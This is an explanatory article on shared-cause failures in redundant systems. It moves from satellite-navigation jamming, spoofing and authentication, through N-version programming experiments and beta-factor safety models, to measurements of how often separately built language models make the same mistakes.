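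On 10 and 11 May 2024, the strongest geomagnetic storm in about twenty years disturbed the ionosphere and interrupted precise tractor guidance in the American Midwest during planting season. This guidance uses corrections from a nearby base station, which rely on the ionosphere delaying signals to the tractor and the station by nearly the same amount. This condition fails when the delay varies sharply over short distances, and using more constellations doesn't restore it.

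A storm is therefore a documented shared cause of lost or degraded service. It seems less likely to cause a large position error without any disagreement among the signals, because a disturbed ionosphere affects signals from different directions unevenly. The remedy for a total loss of service is a source of position that uses no satellite signals.

### Clocks from one supplier

Separate operators can also buy the same parts. Galileo and India's regional system both used rubidium atomic clocks from the Swiss company SpectraTime. By early 2017, about ten clocks had failed on Galileo satellites, and one Indian satellite had lost all three of its clocks.

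The common supplier only partly explains the failures, because most of the failed Galileo clocks were hydrogen masers, a different type. Each Galileo satellite carries four clocks, so the failures left fewer spares but did not end the service. The Indian satellite carried three clocks of the same type, and all three failed.

A defect in a shared type of clock would probably make satellites fail at different times, and each failure would look like an independent satellite fault to a receiver. The main danger is to availability, since two constellations could lose satellites over the same few years. A defect such as a date error in the clocks' software could affect many of them at once, but these failures aren't evidence of one. Buying clocks of different designs from different makers reduces both risks if the makers don't use the same components.

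### One receiver for every constellation

Signals from all four constellations usually enter the user's receiver through one antenna and one set of amplifiers and filters, so a broken antenna cable stops them all at once. Jamming can do the same. A part that delays every signal equally leaves the position correct but makes the receiver's time wrong, by roughly 50 nanoseconds for ten metres of antenna cable.

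Receiver software is the more worrying shared part, because a mistake in it can make good signals from every constellation produce the same wrong position. For example, the receiver has to correct for the Earth's rotation while a signal travels down. Without this correction, a position on the equator would be wrong by more than 30 metres, in nearly the same way for every constellation. A test at a surveyed point would quickly reveal that mistake. Mistakes that appear only under rare conditions are harder to find, like the one that made receivers stop tracking healthy GPS satellites in 2014 because of bad GLONASS data.

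The consistency tests run inside the same software, so they can't reliably catch its mistakes. A second receiver of the same model protects only against broken hardware, but one whose developers wrote their own code can also help catch software mistakes.

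## Do several constellations protect against jamming and false signals?

The failures in the previous sections were accidents, and accidental errors rarely agree exactly. Someone who transmits false signals on purpose can choose errors that agree, which produces a consistent fault.

Deliberate interference also undermines the probability calculation in ARAIM. The receiver multiplies the chance of a GPS-wide fault by the chance of a Galileo-wide fault because one operator's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. But an adversary who wants to make both constellations unusable will attack both at once. The draft default probabilities cover only faults in the satellites and ground segments, not deliberate interference.

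### Why one jammer can silence several constellations

A jammer affects every signal on its frequency, and the constellations share many frequencies. The table lists the centre frequencies of their main civil signals in megahertz.

| Constellation | Upper band | Lower band |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 1575.42 (L1) | 1176.45 (L5) |
| Galileo | 1575.42 (E1) | 1176.45 (E5a) |
| BeiDou | 1575.42 (B1C) and 1561.10 (B1I) | 1176.45 (B2a) |
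| GLONASS | about 1602 (G1) | about 1246 (G2) |

The overlap in frequency lets a receiver use one antenna and one set of radio circuits for several constellations, which keeps phones cheap. It also means noise around 1575 megahertz weakens GPS, Galileo and BeiDou together. GLONASS and BeiDou's older signal are 14 to 27 megahertz away, so they may survive narrow interference, but not interference that covers the whole upper band.

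The clearest measurements of this effect involve a source in space. In *Chasing Lightning*, Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026) searched data recorded by 165 ground stations between January 2019 and May 2026. On 75 days, stations across Europe, Greenland and Canada lost signal quality at the same moment, typically for three to five seconds. On each of those days, the signal-to-noise ratio at one or more stations fell by at least 5 decibels, to about a third of its normal value or less. The largest drop, in Poland in 2025, was 10 decibels, to a tenth of the normal value.

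The interference was about five megahertz wide, centred on 1577.5 megahertz, and it weakened the GPS, Galileo and BeiDou signals at 1575.42 megahertz by nearly the same amount. BeiDou's older signal barely changed during these bursts, but on 15 of the 75 days a second burst followed near its frequency. The researchers have found no such interference near L2 (a GPS frequency at 1227.60 megahertz) or L5, so a receiver that could work on L5 alone would have had usable signals throughout.

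No transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft could have reached all those stations at once. On 11 February 2026, receivers in Amsterdam and Trondheim recorded the same burst, and the researchers compared its arrival times at the two sites. Among the satellites above the horizon for every affected station, only Cosmos 2546 fitted the timing. It is one of six Russian satellites that detect missile launches. Cosmos 2546 was launched in May 2020, so it can't explain the 2019 bursts, but on all 75 days at least one of the six was high above every affected station.

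*Russian Satellites Caught Jamming GPS in Europe* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab at the University of Texas, reports that research at the Spanish company GMV supports the identification, that US Air Force officials have confirmed it, and that the bursts have caused no major disruption. Their purpose is less certain. SpaceNews' *Russia is jamming GPS from space* reports that Humphreys is confident the bursts are deliberate, while Ars Technica's *Tests suggest Russian satellites can jam GPS on a continental scale* (2026) treats the question as open. Most bursts came during working hours on weekdays, which suggests that people were operating the transmitter but doesn't show that they meant to disrupt navigation.

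A second frequency band helps only if the interference doesn't affect it. On 11 November 2025, a burst of radio noise from the Sun weakened every satellite navigation frequency on the sunlit side of the Earth. At a station in South Africa, the L2 and L5 signals fell by up to 17 decibels, to about a fiftieth of their normal strength, for hundreds of seconds. Jammers can cover both bands too. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes interference from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad that reached the study's receiver in Gdynia, Poland, on L1 and L5 in May 2025 and affected all four constellations. Signal quality fell only modestly there, but the receiver was at sea level about 90 kilometres away, normally too far for such interference to reach.

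### Aircraft and ships that lost their position

EASA, the European aviation regulator, reports a notable increase in jamming and spoofing since February 2022, especially near conflict zones. The European Space Agency reports that interference affected more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first.

A single transmitter can affect many users within minutes. On 9 November 2026, about 80 aircraft over the southern North Sea lost GPS within 19 minutes, according to *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026) from HEXBIRD, a little-known analysis site. HEXBIRD places the source at sea level, north of the Dutch island of Texel. *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), from RNTF, an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS, also points to a ship. GPSJAM, a public website that maps interference daily, didn't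 show the event, so daily maps can miss short episodes.

Two larger waves reached northern Europe later that month. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports that a Finnair crew approaching Kuopio, Finland, had to climb away when interference disrupted the guidance. The aircraft then landed on time, on a different runway and from another direction. The outage had little effect because the crew knew that the guidance had failed and had another way to land.

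A second receiver doesn't help against jamming. In August 2025, interference affected a flight carrying the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. In UT Radionavigation Lab's *GNSS Interference Spills Into Civilian Aviation* (2025), Humphreys says that if the pilots changed course because of jamming, both GPS receivers on board were almost certainly jammed. Either receiver could take over if the other broke, but both depended on the same radio signals.

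These flights can't show how well using several constellations would have worked, because airliners still rely on GPS alone. Analysts map interference using the position reports that airliners broadcast, which come from the L1 signal.

### When only GPS is false

If someone imitates only GPS, the receiver can easily detect the attack because GPS and Galileo give different positions. The same happened with the wrong GPS map in the road example, where the GPS pair put the car at kilometre 35 and the Galileo pair put it at kilometre 40.

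Identifying the false constellation is harder. A receiver that relied on the draft default probabilities would discard Galileo and keep the false GPS signals, unless a genuine third constellation agreed with Galileo.

Measurements from the Baltic show how interference can block these other sources. GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University's *GNSS Interference Monitoring in the Baltic Sea* (2025) reports data from a detector that a research vessel carried in and around the Gulf of Gdańsk from 23 June to 14 October 2025. In every major episode, a transmitter imitated GPS while jammers blocked Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. The company and the university had found only jamming in an earlier six-month study on the coast.

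From late June to the end of July, the detector recorded false GPS signals for more than four days, or roughly a tenth of the time. That fraction is about ten million times the draft default probability of a GPS-wide fault. Nearly 30 hours of the false signals came within 48 hours in early July. Signals were free of interference for only 83.2% of the whole period.

In the road example, jamming Galileo leaves the receiver with only the two false GPS transmitters. The receiver then places the car at kilometre 35 with zero residuals, so a fault it could have detected becomes undetectable. A designer can guard against this by making the receiver treat the sudden loss of three constellations as a reason to distrust the fourth.

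Ships in and near the ports of Gdańsk and Gdynia appeared to be tens or even hundreds of kilometres away. One vessel in Gdynia seemed to jump more than 150 kilometres towards Kaliningrad and then move in circles. Ships broadcast their positions to one another through a system called AIS, so the false positions also reached other ships and traffic controllers. All the affected ships reported identical coordinates, so comparing two of their receivers would have shown agreement on a false position.

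The false GPS signals in the Baltic did not agree perfectly with one another. The detector found extremely large residuals, so a consistency test on GPS alone could have raised an alarm. The ships' receivers evidently produced a position anyway, which shows that a check helps only if the receiver acts on the result.

False positions also affect aircraft far from the Baltic. Lo and colleagues found persistent spoofing in Russia, in Myanmar and on the India-Pakistan border. On 1 March 2025, Myanmar had six areas of false positions, and the busiest affected 37 aircraft over 24 hours.

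Manufacturers can test their defences at Jammertest, an annual event on the Norwegian island of Andøya where the authorities deliberately transmit interference. The 2025 event drew 360 participants from 120 organisations, according to heise online's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic* (2025). ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) reports that the authorities carried out hundreds of attacks in one week in 2026 and that simple receivers were constantly wrong. A sports app, for example, recorded endless circles at impossible walking speeds.

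u-blox, the maker of the receiver used in the Turin tests of 2019, says that its newer model compares constellations, looks for sudden jumps and uses Galileo's authentication service. When the organisers imitated only GPS or only Galileo in 2025, this receiver stopped giving a position, while competing ones followed the false track, according to a blog post by techntrek (2026). The post summarises makers' claims about their own products, so it is weak evidence for ranking them. It does show the choice a designer faces when constellations disagree, since this receiver accepted an outage to avoid misleading its user.

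### When every constellation is false

If an attacker fakes both GPS and Galileo signals, both can give the same false position. Adding BeiDou and GLONASS doesn't help if the attacker fakes their signals too.

GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University explain that imitating every constellation on every frequency is complex and costly, so real attackers usually imitate GPS and jam the rest. Each extra constellation therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to fake all the signals consistently. ESA lists spoofing of all bands and constellations among the 2024 Jammertest tests.

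A satellite operator could find it easier to send false signals than someone on the ground would. According to *Russia Has Been Jamming GPS from Space Since 2019* (Goward, 2026), Humphreys argued in 2024 that China's BeiDou satellites could probably imitate GPS and Galileo signals, though nobody has reported them doing so.

Someone can also create false signals by recording real ones and rebroadcasting them, which engineers call meaconing. The receiver then calculates the position of the antenna that picked up the signals and counts the extra delay as part of its clock error. If the rebroadcast covers all constellations, they all give the same wrong position.

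A receiver can still detect false signals because they may come from a few points nearby, while real ones arrive from all over the sky. The detector on the Baltic research vessel used three antennas to compare how signals arrived at each.

Using several constellations can also help a group of drones detect false signals. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) considers an attack that shifts every drone's position by the same amount, so the distances between them still look right. Because the false signals come from a few kilometres away, small differences remain in what each drone receives. With the transmitters five kilometres away and the drones flying straight, a test based on these differences detected the attack in a median of 52% of time windows using GPS alone and 91% with Galileo added. At the worst time of day, the figures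 were 6% and 26%. Galileo helped even though the attacker imitated it too, because each additional satellite gave the test another signal to check.

### Checking who sent a signal

Authentication checks who sent a signal, whether or not it agrees with other signals. Galileo offers this to civil users through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which began service on 24 July 2025. A satellite adds a short code, calculated from its navigation message and a secret key, and reveals the key a little later. The receiver stores the message and code, then uses the key to repeat the calculation, so a forger would need the key before it becomes public.

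Satellites can also authenticate one another's data. In a ten-hour simulation in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026), three satellites initially sent no authentication data of their own, but codes from four others authenticated their data. This keeps more satellites usable, but makes their authentication depend on other satellites.

A valid code shows that the data came from Galileo, but the data can still be wrong. If the GLONASS operators had used such a system in April 2014, the false orbits would probably have carried valid codes, because the operators uploaded them. Receivers that authenticate signals therefore still need consistency tests to detect an operator's mistakes.

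OSNMA also does not protect the measured distance. A rebroadcast signal carries a valid code but arrives late, which makes the measured distance too long. Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service encrypts part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. A receiver stores that part and checks it after OSNMA reveals the key.

On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites, one more than a position requires, broadcast this encrypted signal over Europe for two hours. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that receivers at Jammertest and at ESA's laboratory in the Netherlands used it to calculate their positions. Checks of the service are due in 2027, before it becomes operational. ESA expects the two services together to detect and reject "a wide range of spoofing attacks". But if someone rebroadcasts an encrypted signal,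 the receiver may still need an accurate clock to notice the delay.

Neither service prevents jamming. EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* confirms this for OSNMA, and jamming can also disable the authentication itself. Researchers at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded interference in eastern Estonia, according to RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026). Their receiver never lost the satellites completely, but authentication failed for some of them and was available less often, although nobody was transmitting false signals. RNTF calls the jamming strong, but the researchers' own summary calls it moderate. If it was only moderate, the service may be more fragile than RNTF's headline suggests.

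*GalSAS-SDR-SIM* describes how Galileo's encrypted service gets its delayed keys through OSNMA, so jamming that blocks OSNMA can disable both services.

A receiver that loses authentication must either stop or continue without it. Continuing is risky because jamming can come just before spoofing. In March 2025, for example, an aircraft near Kaliningrad lost its position, reported a false one, lost that too and then recovered its true position, as Lo and colleagues show.

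### One false correction for every satellite

Aircraft can calculate their positions more accurately with services such as WAAS and EGNOS, whose ground stations measure satellite errors and broadcast corrections. A false correction can therefore make the calculated position wrong even when every GPS and Galileo signal is genuine. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* puts the largest possible error at 32 kilometres for receivers using L1 and 6 kilometres for those using L5.

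The article proposes a simple defence based on the small size of real GPS errors. A receiver should stop using a correction service that sends implausibly large corrections for two or more GPS satellites, and should drop any single GPS satellite whose correction exceeds 30 metres. These rules would limit the error to between 300 and 1,500 metres on L1, and between 150 and 750 metres on L5. On a typical day in 2025, corrections from real services stayed below half the proposed alarm threshold, so false alarms should be rare. But the rules don't cover false corrections for the ionosphere or Galileo, and even the reduced errors are far too large for landing.

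A receiver can better detect false correction messages by calculating a second position with ARAIM, without the corrections, and comparing the two positions. This takes more computing power, but a false message can't affect the second position. Authentication for the correction messages is still several years away.

### Checks that don't use satellites

When jamming removes satellite signals, navigation systems can switch to inertial or terrain navigation, according to *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025). Terrain navigation compares the ground below with a stored map. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds these up to estimate movement. Inertial sensors receive no radio signals, so jamming and spoofing can't affect their measurements directly.

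Their errors grow with time. With a constant error b in the measured acceleration, the error in position after a time t is approximately:

position error = ½ × b × t²

An acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared grows into a position error of 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Inertial sensors can therefore detect the sudden 150-kilometre jump in the reported position of the ship in Gdynia, but a false position that drifts slowly may stay within their margin of error. Many systems also use satellite positions to correct the inertial estimate. If they accept false positions for long enough, the inertial estimate shifts too and no longer provides an independent check.

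False correction messages can go undetected in this comparison. They can shift the calculated position by a constant amount without changing the calculated speed or acceleration, so those values still match the inertial sensors' measurements.

Aircraft can also compare their GPS altitude with the altitude from air pressure. The difference between the two normally changes gradually, so a sudden change suggests false signals. Lo and colleagues show such a jump on a Mongolian Airlines flight in December 2023. This check would miss an attack that changes only the aircraft's reported horizontal position. An implausible speed can also reveal false signals. The false circles around the Russian city of Smolensk, for example, imply a speed far too low for an airliner en route.

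A receiver can detect some false signals by comparing their time with its own clock. In one spoofing test in the techntrek post, a timing receiver showed a time three minutes in the past. Even a phone's cheap quartz clock would be off by only about a tenth of a second after a day, so it could easily reveal a three-minute jump. But a shift of a few microseconds is enough to move a pseudorange by a kilometre, and detecting that takes a much more stable clock.

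Radio transmitters on the ground can also provide position. The Baltic states are introducing land-based beacons called R-Mode, and Britain is working on eLoran, according to UNITED24 Media. These signals are stronger at the receiver than satellite signals and use different frequencies, but they cover only certain regions. Humphreys says that nobody has found a replacement for GPS that is cheap, available worldwide, accurate in time and less vulnerable.

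Jamming can stop a service entirely where there is no local alternative to GPS. *GPS jamming in the Baltic region* (Eggert, 2024) reports that Finnair suspended the only daily flight to Tartu, Estonia, in spring 2024 after repeated jamming. The airport then looked for a landing aid that doesn't need GPS. Ground systems can also have a hidden dependence on satellites, because stations that locate an aircraft by comparing signal arrival times need synchronised clocks. If those clocks take their time from GPS, interference near the stations can distort the backup.

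## How much protection do partly independent components give?

A ground station that takes its time from GPS is only a partly independent backup for GPS, and many pairs of components have a similar shared dependency. The protection they give each other depends on how often both are wrong at once. A short formula gives this rate from their two error rates and the correlation between their errors.

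### Two components

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply the formula to two language models that judge the same claims, but it holds for any two components:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the components' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if they fail independently. The first term is how often both would fail at once by chance, and the second is how much the correlation adds.

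Suppose each component is wrong 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both are wrong 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 percentage points, so both are wrong 3.7% of the time. When one component is wrong, the other is right only 63% of the time instead of 90%.

If the only possible answers are yes and no, two components that are both wrong give the same answer. In this false agreement, both accept the same false claim, so the user gets no warning. When many answers are possible, two wrong components may still disagree, and the user may notice the disagreement.

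Correlation between errors matters more when the components are more reliable. If two components are each wrong once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million cases. A correlation of 0.01 makes joint errors 11 times as common, and a correlation of 0.3 makes them about 300 times as common.

The joint error rate also has an upper limit, the smaller of the two error rates, because both components can't be wrong at once more often than the better one is wrong. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, one component is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%. Both are wrong 0.5% of the time if they are independent and 5% of the time at the limit, so the joint error rate can't be calculated from the two error rates alone. At the limit, the weaker component repeats every mistake of the better one, so comparing them never exposes the better one's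 errors.

For GPS and Galileo, the upper limit on the probability of a joint fault is the draft default value for a GPS-wide fault, which is 5,000 times the joint probability calculated by assuming independence. The shared cause used earlier as an illustration would push the joint probability above this limit, so if such a cause existed, the default value for GPS alone would also be too low.

A designer can lose protection by choosing a partner that is less similar but also less accurate. In the 10% example, if one component is replaced with another that is wrong 20% of the time, and the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the two are both wrong 4.4% of the time, up from 3.7%.

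### Majority votes

With three or more components, a system can follow the majority. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) summarises the theorem as saying that if each voter does better than chance and votes independently, a larger panel is more accurate, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. For example, if independent voters are each wrong 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time with three voters, 0.9% with five and 0.09% with nine.

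Correlated voters add less. A formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of votes, where n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average of n measurements, each pair with the same correlation r, varies as much as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Nine voters with a correlation of 0.4 therefore count as 9 / 4.2, or about two, independent voters.

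| Voters | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 27 | 27 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Upper limit | none | 10 | 2.5 |

When voters have an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent votes can never exceed 1/r, however many voters join. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which gives 2.2 effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports 2.6 for a panel of 21 model configurations, yet that panel was more accurate than any of its members. A panel with a low effective number can therefore still be useful, but a designer who treats its 21 votes as independent will greatly overestimate its reliability.

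### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this question decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. With only two versions, a system can stop when they disagree. In the Gothenburg area, for example, Swedish State Railways turned signals red if its two programs gave different results. The predicted gains in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

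Knight and Leveson published a test of this assumption in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

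The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had undergone several million tests. They counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33 for 99% confidence.

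One pair of versions reached the upper limit on joint errors. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs. If their failures had been independent, they would probably not have failed together even once. The correlation between their failures was only about 0.59 because version 20 also failed on hundreds of other inputs, but version 20 gave no protection against version 8's failures.

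Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson later found that different mistakes, in unrelated parts of two programs, could also make both fail on the same input.

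Voting still helped, as a majority of the average group of three versions failed about 40 times in a million, compared with about 700 for the average single version. Based on the published failure counts, the group's rate would have been about one in a million if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so a particular group isn't guaranteed to be better.

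### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three former students criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly objected that the students had worked too casually. Avizienis expected a more rigorous process to remove most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published method, and that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments that reported failure rates. They also pointed out that no controlled experiment had shown that a stricter process would reduce coincident failures.

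The critics also cited their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. But this count doesn't show how often versions fail together, and Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the study had tested independence. A NASA-led experiment tested it with 20 versions, about 921,000 inputs and a process similar to the one the critics recommended. Its results were also inconsistent with independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in the experiment.

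Critics also objected that the task was too small for the programs to differ much. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in the Los Angeles study. Knight and Leveson answered that both programs were small by industry standards. They argued that the longer specification gave the programmers less freedom because it prescribed algorithms and data structures.

The critics also objected to counting every coincident failure, since versions that give different wrong answers do not outvote a correct one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. The difference between a wrong answer and no answer matters for a system that can stop safely, like the Gothenburg signals. But when Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each output, as the critics had suggested, the results did not change.

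The reply answers the objections to the finding on independence well, though Knight and Leveson were defending their own work. It can't show how professional programmers would have done or whether the result holds for other kinds of program. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they tested.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) replicated the original experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the agents the original specification and accepted 48 programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

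Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification given to every agent. Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity had caused their students' shared mistakes.

### Why separate development is not enough

Programmers who never communicate can still find the same inputs difficult. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the share of potential programmers whose programs would fail on x.

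If two programmers work separately, their programs fail independently on any given input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of these squares:

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is unlikely for any real task. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

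Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which programs receive five kinds of input. One kind makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the others are harder. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times the 0.0034% expected if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions a system would need to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, if each version failed on average twice in 10,000 runs. Five would be enough if the versions failed independently, but the system would need 17 under one plausible-looking assumption about how difficulty varies between inputs. They had no data on how difficulty actually varies, so the size of the gap is only an illustration.

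Adding versions can make a system less reliable. If 60% of programmers would write a version that fails on some input, a larger panel of versions is more likely to have a wrong majority on it. This is the jury theorem in reverse, because each voter is more likely to be wrong than right on that input.

Eckhardt and Lee also doubt that a single correlation can describe all of this. Consider two panels of nine members that answer yes-or-no questions. In both, each member is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.4, so both have 2.1 effective votes:

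- **Shared cause:** one cause makes all nine members wrong 4.3% of the time. Otherwise they fail independently, and the majority is wrong about 4.3% of the time.
- **Hard questions:** the members are wrong on 46% of the hardest 22% of questions and never wrong on the rest. The majority is wrong 8.7% of the time, hardly better than a single member.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop with different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the formula becomes:

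chance that both fail = (average of θ for method A × average of θ for method B) + covariance of the two

The covariance measures whether inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If method A has trouble mainly where method B does well, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Satellite navigation and inertial sensors are nearly independent, because jamming and the gradual build-up of inertial errors are unrelated. Different satellite constellations are less independent of each other, since a solar storm can affect them all.

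Littlewood and colleagues warn that nobody can currently justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. The correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's programs was positive, except in a rather contrived comparison that included programs with deliberately inserted errors, where it was negative. Even so, two different methods should normally do better than the same method used twice, provided they are equally reliable. A very different but much less reliable method can still make the pair worse.

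The advantage also depends on how the system combines its components. If a system works as long as any one component does, then in the model it is best to spread the available methods as evenly as possible. With majority voting among three components, there is no such simple rule, and three different methods can do worse than one method used three times.

### The beta factor

Engineers who design alarms and emergency shutdown systems seldom know how hard each situation is for each component. They often use the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting all the components at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the beta-factor model to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and call it perhaps the most widely used model across industries.

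Suppose a plant has two pressure sensors, and either one can trigger a shutdown. Each sensor develops hidden faults at a rate λ, and technicians find them only at tests spaced a time τ apart. With beta factor β, the average probability that both sensors fail when needed is approximately:

((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The first term covers separate failures and the second covers shared causes. With three sensors, two of which must work, the first term triples and the second stays the same.

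If λτ is 0.02, a single sensor fails to respond 1% of the time. With a beta factor of 5%, the two-sensor system fails 0.062% of the time, and shared causes account for 0.05 percentage points of that. If every sensor became ten times as reliable but the beta factor stayed the same, shared causes would account for about 98% of the remaining failures. Extra sensors can't reduce failures from shared causes, so at a beta factor of 5% they can make the system at most 20 times as reliable as one sensor.

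IEC 61508, an international safety standard, provides a checklist of 37 questions for choosing the beta factor. The answers give values of 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that act on their signals. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many questions are ambiguous and the scores seem somewhat arbitrary. The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause disables every component, so it can overestimate the risk of failure in large groups.

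The draft defaults for satellite navigation imply very different beta factors for Galileo and GPS. If a constellation-wide fault affected every satellite, such faults would account for about 87% of the time that a given Galileo satellite was faulty, but only 0.1% for a GPS satellite. On these cautious assumptions, other Galileo satellites give little protection against a faulty one.

### Why tests rarely settle the question

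Testing two components separately takes far fewer tests than measuring how often they fail together. By the statistical rule that Littlewood and colleagues describe, about 4,600 tests without a failure show with 99% confidence that a component fails at most once in 1,000 uses. Showing that a pair fails together at most once in a million uses takes about 4.6 million tests without a joint failure. Multiplying the failure rates from separate tests would avoid this larger test, but it assumes that the components fail independently, which separate tests don't establish.

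In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They also find the theoretical arguments for this assumption too weak.

According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used separately developed software in the A320, A330 and A340, but the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

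## Do separately built AI models make the same mistakes?

Measuring how often two aircraft programs fail together can take millions of runs. Language models fail often enough that researchers can measure this using a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers, and they have done so instead of assuming that the models fail independently.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards of model test scores. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

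When both models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% of the time on the second. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, the rates would have been 13% and 33%. Chance agreement is lower on the first leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options, while those on the second have four. Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than chance.

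The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally plausible, but they rarely are. Two models with nothing in common would probably choose the same well-written wrong option, so the gap between the observed and chance figures overstates how much the models have in common. This makes no difference to someone who relies on a panel of models, because the two models still agree on a wrong answer.

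Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature adds to the agreement. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On the second, sharing a developer added 2.2 points, and the architecture was often unknown. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 5 points more often on the first leaderboard and 13.5 points more often on the second. So the models a designer would most want on a panel are also the most alike in their mistakes.

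Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure corrects for the agreement that two accurate models would reach by chance, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so it takes into account when a model is nearly split between options.

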